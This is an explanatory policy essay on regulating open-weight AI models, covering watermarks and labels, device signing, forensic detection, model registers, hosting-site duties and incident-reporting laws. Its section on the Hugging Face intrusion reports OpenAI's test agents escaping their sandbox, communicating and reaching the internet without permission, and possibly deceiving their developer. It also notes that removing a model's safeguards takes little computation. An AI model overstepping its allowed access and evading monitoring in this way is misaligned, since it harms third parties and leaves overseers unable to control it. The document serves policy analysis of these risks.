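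Someone who wants to check a picture without relying on the platform has to know which detector to use. According to IPTC, fact-checkers currently upload a picture to each AI company's detector in turn. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of 13 companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a public signpost in each file that shows which detector to use.

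All these upload tests used popular generators, nearly all of which mark their output. A picture from an open-weight model that adds no mark would fail at the first step, however well the platform handled marks.

### What platforms must do in California and China

From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and tell users if it shows that AI made or altered the content. Users must also be able to inspect the data. The rules cover social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and standalone search engines with more than two million monthly users, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Platforms that break the rules face the same daily penalties as developers.

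In the example above, suppose every platform read every surviving mark and displayed the label prominently. The share of AI pictures with a visible label would rise from 40 to 72 per cent, and the chance that an unlabelled picture was AI-made would fall from 20 to 11 per cent. That is a large gain for ordinary content. But if only a tenth of the AI pictures in a deceptive category arrive with a mark, even these platforms can label only that tenth. The duty may also not cover a watermark that follows a company's private design, because it is not a widely adopted standard.

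The EU has no equally direct rule. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. The Code of Practice encourages, but does not require, signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata.

China's rules go further because they also deal with content that arrives without a mark. Under labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025, platforms sort AI content into three categories and add a matching notice. Content is confirmed as AI-made if its metadata contains an AI mark. It is probable if it has no such mark but the user declares that AI made it. It is suspected if it has neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI generation.

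Three categories give viewers more information than a single label, since a notice that AI is suspected leaves room for error. People who use an unmarked model to deceive won't declare it, so the third category, suspected AI content, is the only one likely to include their pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the measures also penalise removing labels and wrongly labelling human work as AI-made. Enforcement has reached at least some large companies. In April 2026, China's internet regulator warned three of ByteDance's AI services about missing labels, according to the marketing company Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026).

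### Signing genuine photographs

Camera makers can mark genuine pictures instead of trying to mark every fake. A camera or phone signs each photograph as it takes it. Google's Pixel 10 phone has done this since August 2025, and some Sony cameras can too. YouTube shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on videos whose signed metadata supports it.

California will require makers of cameras, phones and similar devices to offer signing from January 2028. The record must include the manufacturer, the device and the time of capture, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Signing must be on by default, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The requirement covers only devices first produced for sale in the state from January 2028, so most people won't own a covered device for years.

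Like the "TRUE" tags in Pennycook's experiment, signatures on genuine pictures mean that viewers no longer have to treat every unmarked picture as probably genuine. Signing also doesn't depend on the cooperation of people who run open-weight models, because honest photographers have a reason to keep their signatures, whereas deceivers have a reason to remove AI marks.

The cost falls on people whose genuine pictures have no signature. If s is the share of genuine pictures that carry one, the chance that a picture with neither a mark nor a signature is AI-made becomes

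a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)(1 − s)].

With a at 0.3 and m at 0.8, the chance that a picture with no mark or signature is AI-made is 7.9 per cent when nobody signs genuine pictures. It rises to 14.6 per cent when half of genuine pictures are signed, and to 46.2 per cent when nine-tenths are. To a stranger, a genuine but unsigned photograph from an old phone would then be almost as likely to be AI-made as not.

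Those affected would include people who cannot afford a new phone and people in countries where few such phones are sold. A witness to police violence might turn signing off because the record of the device and time could help the police identify them. Others would lose the signature without choosing to, since cropping can break it and platforms often strip it. If newsrooms or courts began to expect signatures, these people would have the most trouble being believed.

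People may also infer too much from a signature. It shows that a device recorded a picture at a certain time, but not that the caption is accurate. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe false claims paired with real photographs when AI images carried labels. A prominent notice that a photograph is genuine could strengthen this effect.

### Detecting unmarked content

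Forensic detection looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident, such as unusual pixel patterns. Unlike a mark, it needs no cooperation from the developer or user, so it could in principle identify output from an open-weight model. China's category of suspected content largely depends on forensic detection.

The EU's Code makes forensic detection optional. When the European Commission published the Code, it judged that no forensic detector was mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. Companies that offer a detector may restrict its results to verified experts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that detectors also often perform poorly on content from unfamiliar generators. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, because anyone can alter one to make a new version.

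Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when AI pictures are rare. A hypothetical detector catches 90 per cent of AI pictures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones. If only a tenth of the 300 AI pictures in the first example carry a mark, 270 AI pictures and 700 genuine ones are unmarked. The detector flags 243 of those AI pictures and 35 of the genuine ones, so 87 per cent of its warnings are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 unmarked pictures are AI-made, it flags 18 AI pictures and 49 genuine ones, so only 27 per cent of its warnings are correct.

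YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove the labels it adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This lets honest creators remove mistaken labels, but deceivers can also use it to remove correct ones. The share of YouTube videos with a label rose sharply for those uploaded from July, possibly because of the new system. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not tell how many of the new labels were correct.

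People cannot reliably recognise AI content when labels are missing. The researchers spent considerable time on five posts that the platform had already labelled as AI, and still could not identify them as AI-made. Viewers with less time may go by taste. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to attribute unlabelled artworks they liked to humans, whether or not humans had made them.

A detector is more useful when someone can investigate its warnings. A newspaper's picture editor can ask the sender of a flagged photograph for the original file and other shots of the same scene. Even if half the detector's warnings are wrong, it may still save the editor work, but public labels with the same error rate would discredit many genuine photographs.

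## Registering models and regulating the sites that host them

A model register is an official list of AI models or services that developers must report to regulators. China lists services that companies offer to the public, and the EU lists models whose training took an exceptional amount of computation. Neither list includes the copies and altered versions that people make of an open-weight model. Many of these are stored on hosting sites, which California will regulate directly from January 2027.

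### What China and the EU put on their lists

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require any company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes the names of filed services. It counted 302 at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. Apps that only connect to a filed model need a simpler local registration.

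Filing involves testing the model. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model was expected to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 test questions, and to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. Companies that built on someone else's foundation model were also supposed to choose a filed one, which gave officials some influence over the open-weight models in public products. But the measures don't apply to people who develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a student who runs a downloaded model at home doesn't have to file anything.

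The EU's register covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (individual additions or multiplications). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. The deadline can start before the model reaches the threshold because companies allocate computing power well before training and can usually foresee the total, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

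The list should be short. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 publicly announced models above the threshold, from 12 developers.

Some strong open-weight models fall below the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Unlike the factories that stayed just below a reporting threshold, the developer probably wasn't trying to avoid the rule, since an efficient design saves money anyway. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

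Developers of smaller open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

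If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate the model and add it to the list, and a scientific panel can alert it to candidates (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 113*). Designation should work better for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can download the weights and count the parameters. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines on the same scale as those for missing marks (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

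The US has no federal register of AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, whereas Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Approval before release matters most for open-weight models, because a regulator that objects after release cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

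### One open model, from training to a private computer

A French company training an open-weight model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would know from its computing budget that it will cross the threshold, so it should notify the Commission before training ends. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argues that this leaves room for dispute over whether the Act's duties apply to an unreleased model. A developer that thought they did not apply might notify the Commission only when it published the weights.

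The company then uploads the weights to a hosting site. The site can count downloads, but other people soon put copies on their own sites, and no official list includes these copies. Some users compress the model or merge it with another, and they don't have to notify anyone.

In principle, fine-tuning can create a new entry, because anyone who changes a model significantly enough takes on a provider's duties. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the French model, that is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the estimated computation for training Kimi K2 from scratch.

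Few people who modify a model use anywhere near a third of the computation that went into training it, even when the model is small. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning takes roughly as much computation per token as the original training, so a modifier would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. A hobbyist who uses 100 million tokens would reach only 1/50,000 of that amount.

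The one-third rule spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Removing a model's safeguards or teaching it to imitate one person's face takes very little computation. The Commission could argue that a low-compute modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but it would first have to learn that someone had made the modification.

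| Step | EU register | Chinese filing | Hosting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Above the threshold, if the developer notifies | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Release of the weights | Same entry | Not recorded unless someone offers a public service | Recorded |
| Copying | Not recorded | Not recorded | Each site records only its own copies |
| Fine-tuning | Only above about a third of the original computation | Not recorded | Only if the user uploads the result |
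| Public chatbot built on the model | Not recorded | Recorded, if offered in China | Not recorded |
| Private use | Not recorded | Not recorded | The download, but not the use |

China's list is better for finding companies that offer an open model to the public, and the EU's for finding the large developers whose models others build on. Inspectors can use either as a starting point, as they could with the list of polluting plants in Gujarat. But the Indian regulator knew where all the pollution came from, whereas most of what people do with an open-weight model comes after its last official entry.

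The Commission's strongest power has the same limit. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. With an open-weight model, the Commission could have the developer's page taken down and might persuade other sites to remove their copies, but copies on private disks would remain.

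### Testing whether one model descends from another

An altered model often appears online under a new name, with no mention of the original model. If investigators could identify the original, they would know which watermark to look for and which developer to ask. Researchers have developed tests for this that compare either the models' weights or their answers.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models were trained separately by comparing their weights. Training starts from random weights, so the neurons in separately trained models end up in unrelated orders. Fine-tuning mostly preserves the order. The test measures how well two models match, then repeats the measurement after each of 999 random shuffles of one model's neurons. If the models are unrelated, the unshuffled pair has a one in 1,000 chance of matching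 better than all 999 shuffled pairs.

In a test on all 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models, this approach correctly identified every related pair, even when one model had been extensively fine-tuned. The basic version assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the model. A second version works despite many disguises and changes of architecture, but it no longer gives an exact probability of error. It could also show which parts of a smaller Llama model came from a larger one.

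A hosting site would have to compare each upload with many possible parents, and each comparison would add to the chance of a false match, as it does when a platform checks for many watermarks. If each comparison has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false match, an unrelated model checked against 100 candidates has about a 10 per cent chance of matching at least one. The site would need a stricter threshold or a second test before accusing anyone.

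Investigators who can query a model but not see its weights have a harder task. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave pairs of models the same prompts and checked whether they chose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive results were correct.

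As with detectors of AI pictures, a much larger share of the test's positive results would be wrong on a site where derived models were rare. Suppose half of 1,000 models are derived, the test finds 85 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of its positive results are correct. It then finds 425 derived models and wrongly flags about 47 of the other 500. If only 50 of the 1,000 were derived, the same test would find about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 90 unrelated models, so about two-thirds of its positive results would be wrong.

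Even a correct result identifies only the parent model. It doesn't show who altered the model or whether the new version still marks its output. Someone has to test the marking by generating content with the new version.

### California's duty on hosting sites

From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) prohibits hosting sites from knowingly offering a generative AI system that doesn't add the disclosures California requires of developers. SB 1000 kept this rule but greatly increased its reach by removing the user threshold for developers. It also dropped the requirement for a visible label, so sites now have to look only for the hidden mark.

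The definition of a hosting site is missing a word or two, but Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) reads it as covering any website that lets a Californian download the source code or weights of a generative system. The definition sets no minimum size, so it probably includes a university that keeps copies of a few models as well as Hugging Face and GitHub.

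It is less clear which files the duty covers. Since California requires no marks in text, a site can presumably keep offering text-only language models. Many uploads to sites for image models are small add-ons made by LoRA fine-tuning. An add-on generates nothing until a user combines it with a full model, so a court might not consider it a system.

Old models are another problem because the hosting clause makes no exception for models released before it took effect. The two Stable Diffusion models from 2022 that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested left no detectable watermark. Someone could argue that a published study is enough to show that a site is knowingly hosting a noncompliant model. The site could reply that developers only have to add marks where this is technically feasible, and that nobody can add one to copies released years ago. But it may well be feasible to replace the site's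 copy with a marked version.

A hosting site could afford the computing needed to check its models. Hugging Face had over 50,000 text-to-image models when Hawkins and colleagues studied it. Generating 20 pictures with each, at ten seconds a picture, would take about 2,800 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly $5,600 at $2 an hour. The labour would cost far more, because many models need their own software and each may use a different mark. California requires developers to provide free checking tools that accept requests from other programs, which would help if small developers actually provided them.

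However, the law doesn't require sites to check for missing marks. A site can avoid knowing about them by not testing, just as a developer can avoid knowing about altered versions of its model by not looking for them. A developer who learns that a licensee has disabled the mark also doesn't have to tell the site hosting the altered model, though a simple amendment could require it.

The usual penalty of $5,000 per violation applies, but the rule that counts each day as a separate violation does not mention hosting sites. A site that knowingly keeps one unmarked model online for a year might therefore owe only $5,000. If a court counted each model as a separate violation, a site hosting 50,000 unmarked models would owe $250 million.

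In June, GitHub joined Hugging Face and others in objecting to licence revocation. The announcement doesn't mention the hosting clause, although that clause applies to GitHub more directly than the dispute over other developers' licences does.

### What happened when a site banned deepfake models

The best evidence on what hosting sites can achieve comes from models that imitate real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied Civitai, a site popular with people who make and share image models. By December 2024, users had uploaded 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity", nearly all designed to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. These variants had 14.9 million downloads. Some depicted people who were not widely known, including an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake variants that the researchers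 examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 per cent depicted women.

Only 2,804 accounts had posted a celebrity variant, and one of them had posted 975. The more active half of the accounts posted 96 per cent of the variants, an average of more than 23 each, while the other half posted just one each. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning prolific uploaders, which would mean acting against hundreds of people rather than millions of downloaders.

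Downloads were less concentrated, with the 100 most popular variants accounting for about 1.4 million, or just under 10 per cent of the total. A site that removed only the most notorious models would leave most downloads unaffected.

Deepfake models also made up a larger share of the models on Civitai than on Hugging Face. Among variants of Stable Diffusion, the share was 11 per cent on Civitai and 0.3 per cent on Hugging Face. Among the newer Flux models, it was 35 per cent and 14 per cent. Hugging Face prohibited content that depicted people without their consent. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site, but not the models that could make them, so uploaders could comply by choosing non-sexual example pictures.

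The rules are probably not the whole explanation, since the sites attract different users and the researchers selected models from each slightly differently. Hugging Face also hosted nearly 200 deepfake variants despite its rules. But Civitai enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children much more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce realistic pictures of minors, so a site can evidently keep some material out when it looks for it.

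Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. The ban was a natural test of whether models removed from one site would move to another. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

By Hawkins and colleagues' count, Civitai had hosted almost seven times that many a few months before the ban. Most of the models may therefore have become harder to find, although neither figure includes models people kept on their own computers or exchanged in private groups. The figures also don't measure how many deepfakes people made before and after the ban. It could have stopped many newcomers while barely affecting users who already had the models they wanted.

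Civitai's own principles had not been enough, but pressure from payment companies worked because the site needed them to stay in business. Like the Swiss banks that the US pressured over tax evasion, these companies are a small group of firms with a lot to lose, standing between the authorities and many anonymous people. But a payment company has little reason to distinguish carefully between lawful and unlawful models, because it loses almost nothing by dropping one small customer.

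### Where a narrow duty would help

These results support putting duties on large developers and large hosting sites rather than on everyone who touches a model. About a dozen companies had trained models above the EU threshold by mid-2025, and regulators could inspect all of them. A large site already stores the models, records who uploaded them and decides what appears in its search results. It could show whether each image model marks its output, and remove altered versions when it receives evidence that they don't. Many casual users would then use a model that marks its output because it was the easiest to find.

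Some supporters of California's rules want broader coverage. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, argued that every creator of a generative system should have to maintain its marks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). WITNESS warned that if only some AI content is marked, the public will learn that marks are unreliable. This concern is reasonable, but if thousands of hobbyists ignored a broader duty, there would still be a mix of marked and unmarked content.

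Compliance would also take small developers more work per user. A large company can build one watermark and checking tool for millions of users, while a student who publishes an image model for 50 people has to do much of the same work or find someone else's tool that fits. Sites could reduce this work by offering a standard watermark for uploaders to add to their models and testing it for them. If sites instead required every uploader to sign a guarantee, careful amateurs might stop publishing, and dishonest ones might sign anyway.

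Hosting sites also have an incentive to remove too many models. Suppose a site receives a complaint about a free model, and one in ten such complaints is correct. Leaving the model up without checking carries an expected penalty of up to $500. A proper check costs $200 in staff time, and deleting the model costs the site almost nothing. The cheapest policy is to delete every model that draws a complaint, including nine lawful models for each unlawful one. The law could weaken this incentive by requiring complainants to supply test pictures, giving uploaders time to respond, and protecting sites that investigate in good faith.

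A site may also leave a jurisdiction. Civitai blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025 rather than comply with the Online Safety Act. If smaller sites did the same in California, residents would lose access to lawful models too, while anyone able to disguise their location could still download the unlawful ones. A duty that applied only above a certain number of downloads would give small sites less reason to leave, but uploaders could then move to them.

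Finally, people can distribute models without any hosting site. On peer-to-peer networks, users download pieces of a file directly from each other, so there is no central copy to remove. Meta's first Llama model spread this way in March 2023, about a week after the company offered it to approved researchers only. The French company Mistral has deliberately released models through such networks. Determined users will find these files, but they have to know what to look for and trust that a stranger's file is safe to open. Those inconveniences would keep displacement down, but they would shrink quickly if a popular foreign site offered the same models with a search box and example pictures.

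## Reporting AI incidents when no company runs the model

People can report an AI incident only if they know that it happened and that AI was involved. A company that runs its own model can usually learn both from its logs. When someone misuses a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer may hear about it only from the police or the news, if at all. The main incident-reporting laws still put the duty to report on developers.

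### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest general-purpose models since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state deadlines below come from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The EU deadlines come from the AI Act and a voluntary code for general-purpose models, which is separate from the code on marking.

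| | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Developers | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
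| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | National authority where the incident happened | 15 days, or less for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until at least December 2027.

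The state laws cover only "critical safety incidents", and three of the four categories require harm. Two cover deaths or injuries, one after unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other after loss of control of the model. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

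New York amended its law in March 2026 to match many of California's definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. Illinois has also passed a law with the same definition of an incident, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

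There is no official count of reports yet. California is due to start publishing anonymised annual summaries in January 2027, and New York a year later. In August 2026, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### When the developer has released the weights

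A capable open-weight model can fall well below the states' threshold. Kimi K2's estimated training computation is about 3 per cent of that threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

If an open-weight model exceeds the threshold, its developer still has to report incidents. But the deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, and the developer has no logs from other people's computers. The category for unauthorised access to weights hardly applies, because anyone may download them. On the most natural reading, a company that alters the model has no duty to report incidents itself unless it also uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

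New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, anticipated part of this problem when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Her memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of its own knowledge. That is fair to the developer, but a regulator might learn no more from the report than from news coverage.

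California and New York can fine developers for failing to report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine in California is $1 million. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. A smaller company that released a very large open model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under these penalty clauses if it didn't.

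### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models as agents to see how well they could hack, when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the models and held the logs, so it was in the best position to report the intrusion, but Hugging Face reported it first.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. It then notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

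OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and using the internet when they weren't supposed to. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the company opened a security incident. But the people leading the response did not know about the agents' communication or understand its significance, and the tests resumed. So holding the logs is not enough if nobody connects what different teams find in them.

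The law probably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena think the law is less clear. They argue that the agents may have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. KQED interprets the exception for tests more broadly, to cover the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

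Arnold and Llerena object more generally to such definitions. A regulator often needs the details of an incident to tell whether a model deceived its developer or what the incident implies about future risk. But the law makes these judgments a condition for sending the report that would supply those details.

A broader definition would still not settle when the reporting period starts. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's rule would have required a report by 4 August and New York's by 23 July. If its team's observations in late May counted as discovery, California's deadline would have been around the second week of June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

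The public learned more because OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. Almost all the data they analysed came from 7 to 13 July, according to Redwood Research, so they did not investigate the signs in May. They also did not examine whether OpenAI had responded properly. OpenAI decided what the independent investigators could investigate, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors.

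Disclosure also had legal consequences for OpenAI. California's Attorney General announced an investigation and then sued the company in November, alleging inadequate safeguards. Another company with a similar incident that no outsider has noticed might decide it is safer not to report it.

If an anonymous person had carried out the same attack with a downloaded model, Hugging Face could still have detected it and told the public on 16 July. But the 21 July disclosure would not have happened, because no company would have had logs linking the attack to a particular model. The METR investigation could not have happened either.

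Open-weight models can also help victims investigate. Hugging Face's engineers first tried to analyse the attack with OpenAI's tools, but safeguards against misuse blocked them, according to Defense One (2026). They used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

### A misused model on a private computer

In May 2024, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a Wisconsin man accused of using the image model Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Prosecutors said he had sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy through Instagram. Instagram reported the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes such reports to the police. Investigators then found more evidence on his laptop.

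The developer could not have detected this, and it was not obvious who the developer was. Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, said the man was believed to have used an earlier version released by Runway. A site offering the model could have recorded his download but could not have distinguished it from thousands of lawful ones. Instagram could see the pictures and the account that sent them, but not the software running on the man's computer.

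| | Hugging Face intrusion | Wisconsin case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Held the logs and could identify its models | Had no record of how anyone used the model |
| Hosting site | Was itself the victim | Could record a download, but not the use |
| Platform | Played no part | Saw the pictures and the sender's account |
| Victim | Detected the attack, but not who ran the models | Knew the account and, according to prosecutors, how the man made the pictures |

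The boy knew how the man had made the pictures only because the man told him. Most people who receive a fake picture or voice message do not know which model produced it.

No AI incident law would have required a report, even if today's laws had been in force, because Stable Diffusion is far too small to fall under the state laws or the EU's systemic-risk rules. Instagram made the report because US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of, however the offender made it. The duty depended on the content, which Instagram could see, so it worked even though Instagram couldn't see the model. But it would have produced no report if the man had kept the pictures on his laptop, because platforms can report only what passes through them.

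### What happened when banks had to report their customers

Someone who reports suspected misuse of AI has to make a judgment, as banks do when they report suspected money laundering. Employers that report wages, as in the Danish tax study, don't have to, because they know exactly what they paid.

US banks generally have 30 days to file a suspicious-activity report after they detect a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. They must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects them from lawsuits over it. These protections address two reasons a bank might not report, but they don't specify how suspicious a transaction has to be.

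In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, published in 2011, the economist Előd Takáts showed how heavy fines for silence can make reports less useful. Here is a simplified version of the argument. Suppose a transaction has a chance x of being money laundering, and the authorities have a chance q of later discovering laundering that the bank did not report. If the fine is F and a report costs c, the bank reports whenever

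xqF > c.

If a report costs the bank $100, and unreported laundering has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered and drawing a $100,000 fine, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1 per cent chance of being laundering. If the fine rises to $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent.

Suppose 1,000 transactions each have a 20 per cent chance of being laundering, 9,000 have a 2 per cent chance, and 90,000 have a 0.5 per cent chance. With the lower fine, the bank files 10,000 reports, about 380 of which concern real laundering. With the higher fine, it files 100,000 reports, about 830 of which do. But if investigators have time for only 5,000 reports and cannot tell which are the most suspicious, they find about 190 cases with the lower fine and about 42 with the higher one.

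Takáts found that the US evidence was consistent with this theory, and suggested lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report. US banks filed about 200,000 reports in 2001 and more than 500,000 in 2005. Financial institutions of all kinds filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4 per cent of its reports. Banks have an interest in showing that reporting is wasteful, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so this figure probably understates how useful the reports are.

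The state AI laws are more likely to give regulators too few reports than too many, because they define incidents so narrowly that even the intrusion into Hugging Face fell outside the definition. A broad reporting duty on hosting sites or platforms could have the effect Takáts describes. A site that faced a large fine for missing a harmful model would have good reason to report every model anyone complained about.

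### Letters to people whose data someone stole

When someone steals personal data, the thief is usually unknown, so data-breach laws require the company that held the data to notify the people affected. California's law, the first in the US, took effect in 2003, and every state now has one.

Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti measured the effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, published in 2011. They used identity-theft complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and differences in when states adopted their laws. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. The researchers cite an estimate that breaches cause up to 35 per cent of known identity thefts, which would make the reduction at most about 2 per cent of the total.

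Several things limit what a notification can achieve. The thief already has the data, and many people ignore the letter or don't know what to do. A company may also fail to notice the breach. Letters could lead more victims to notice identity theft and complain, in which case the study would understate how much the laws reduced identity theft.

Breach laws and existing cybersecurity laws work even when nobody has identified the attacker, which makes them useful for incidents involving open-weight models. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, for example, organisations such as hospitals and power companies must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident, whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or no AI at all. Regulators could learn about AI misuse by adding a question about it to these reports, without creating a separate system.

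But a breach law helps only people whose data a company holds. Nobody has a list of everyone who might receive a cloned voice or a forged photograph. A bank that notices fraudsters imitating its staff can warn its customers, but a private person whose likeness appears in a forged video may have no such organisation to warn others.

### Who else could report

The state laws already let the public report critical safety incidents, but the offices must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's. The form includes a question about why the incident qualifies as critical, which few victims could answer. A victim could more easily describe what happened, attach the message or picture, and leave the legal classification to officials.

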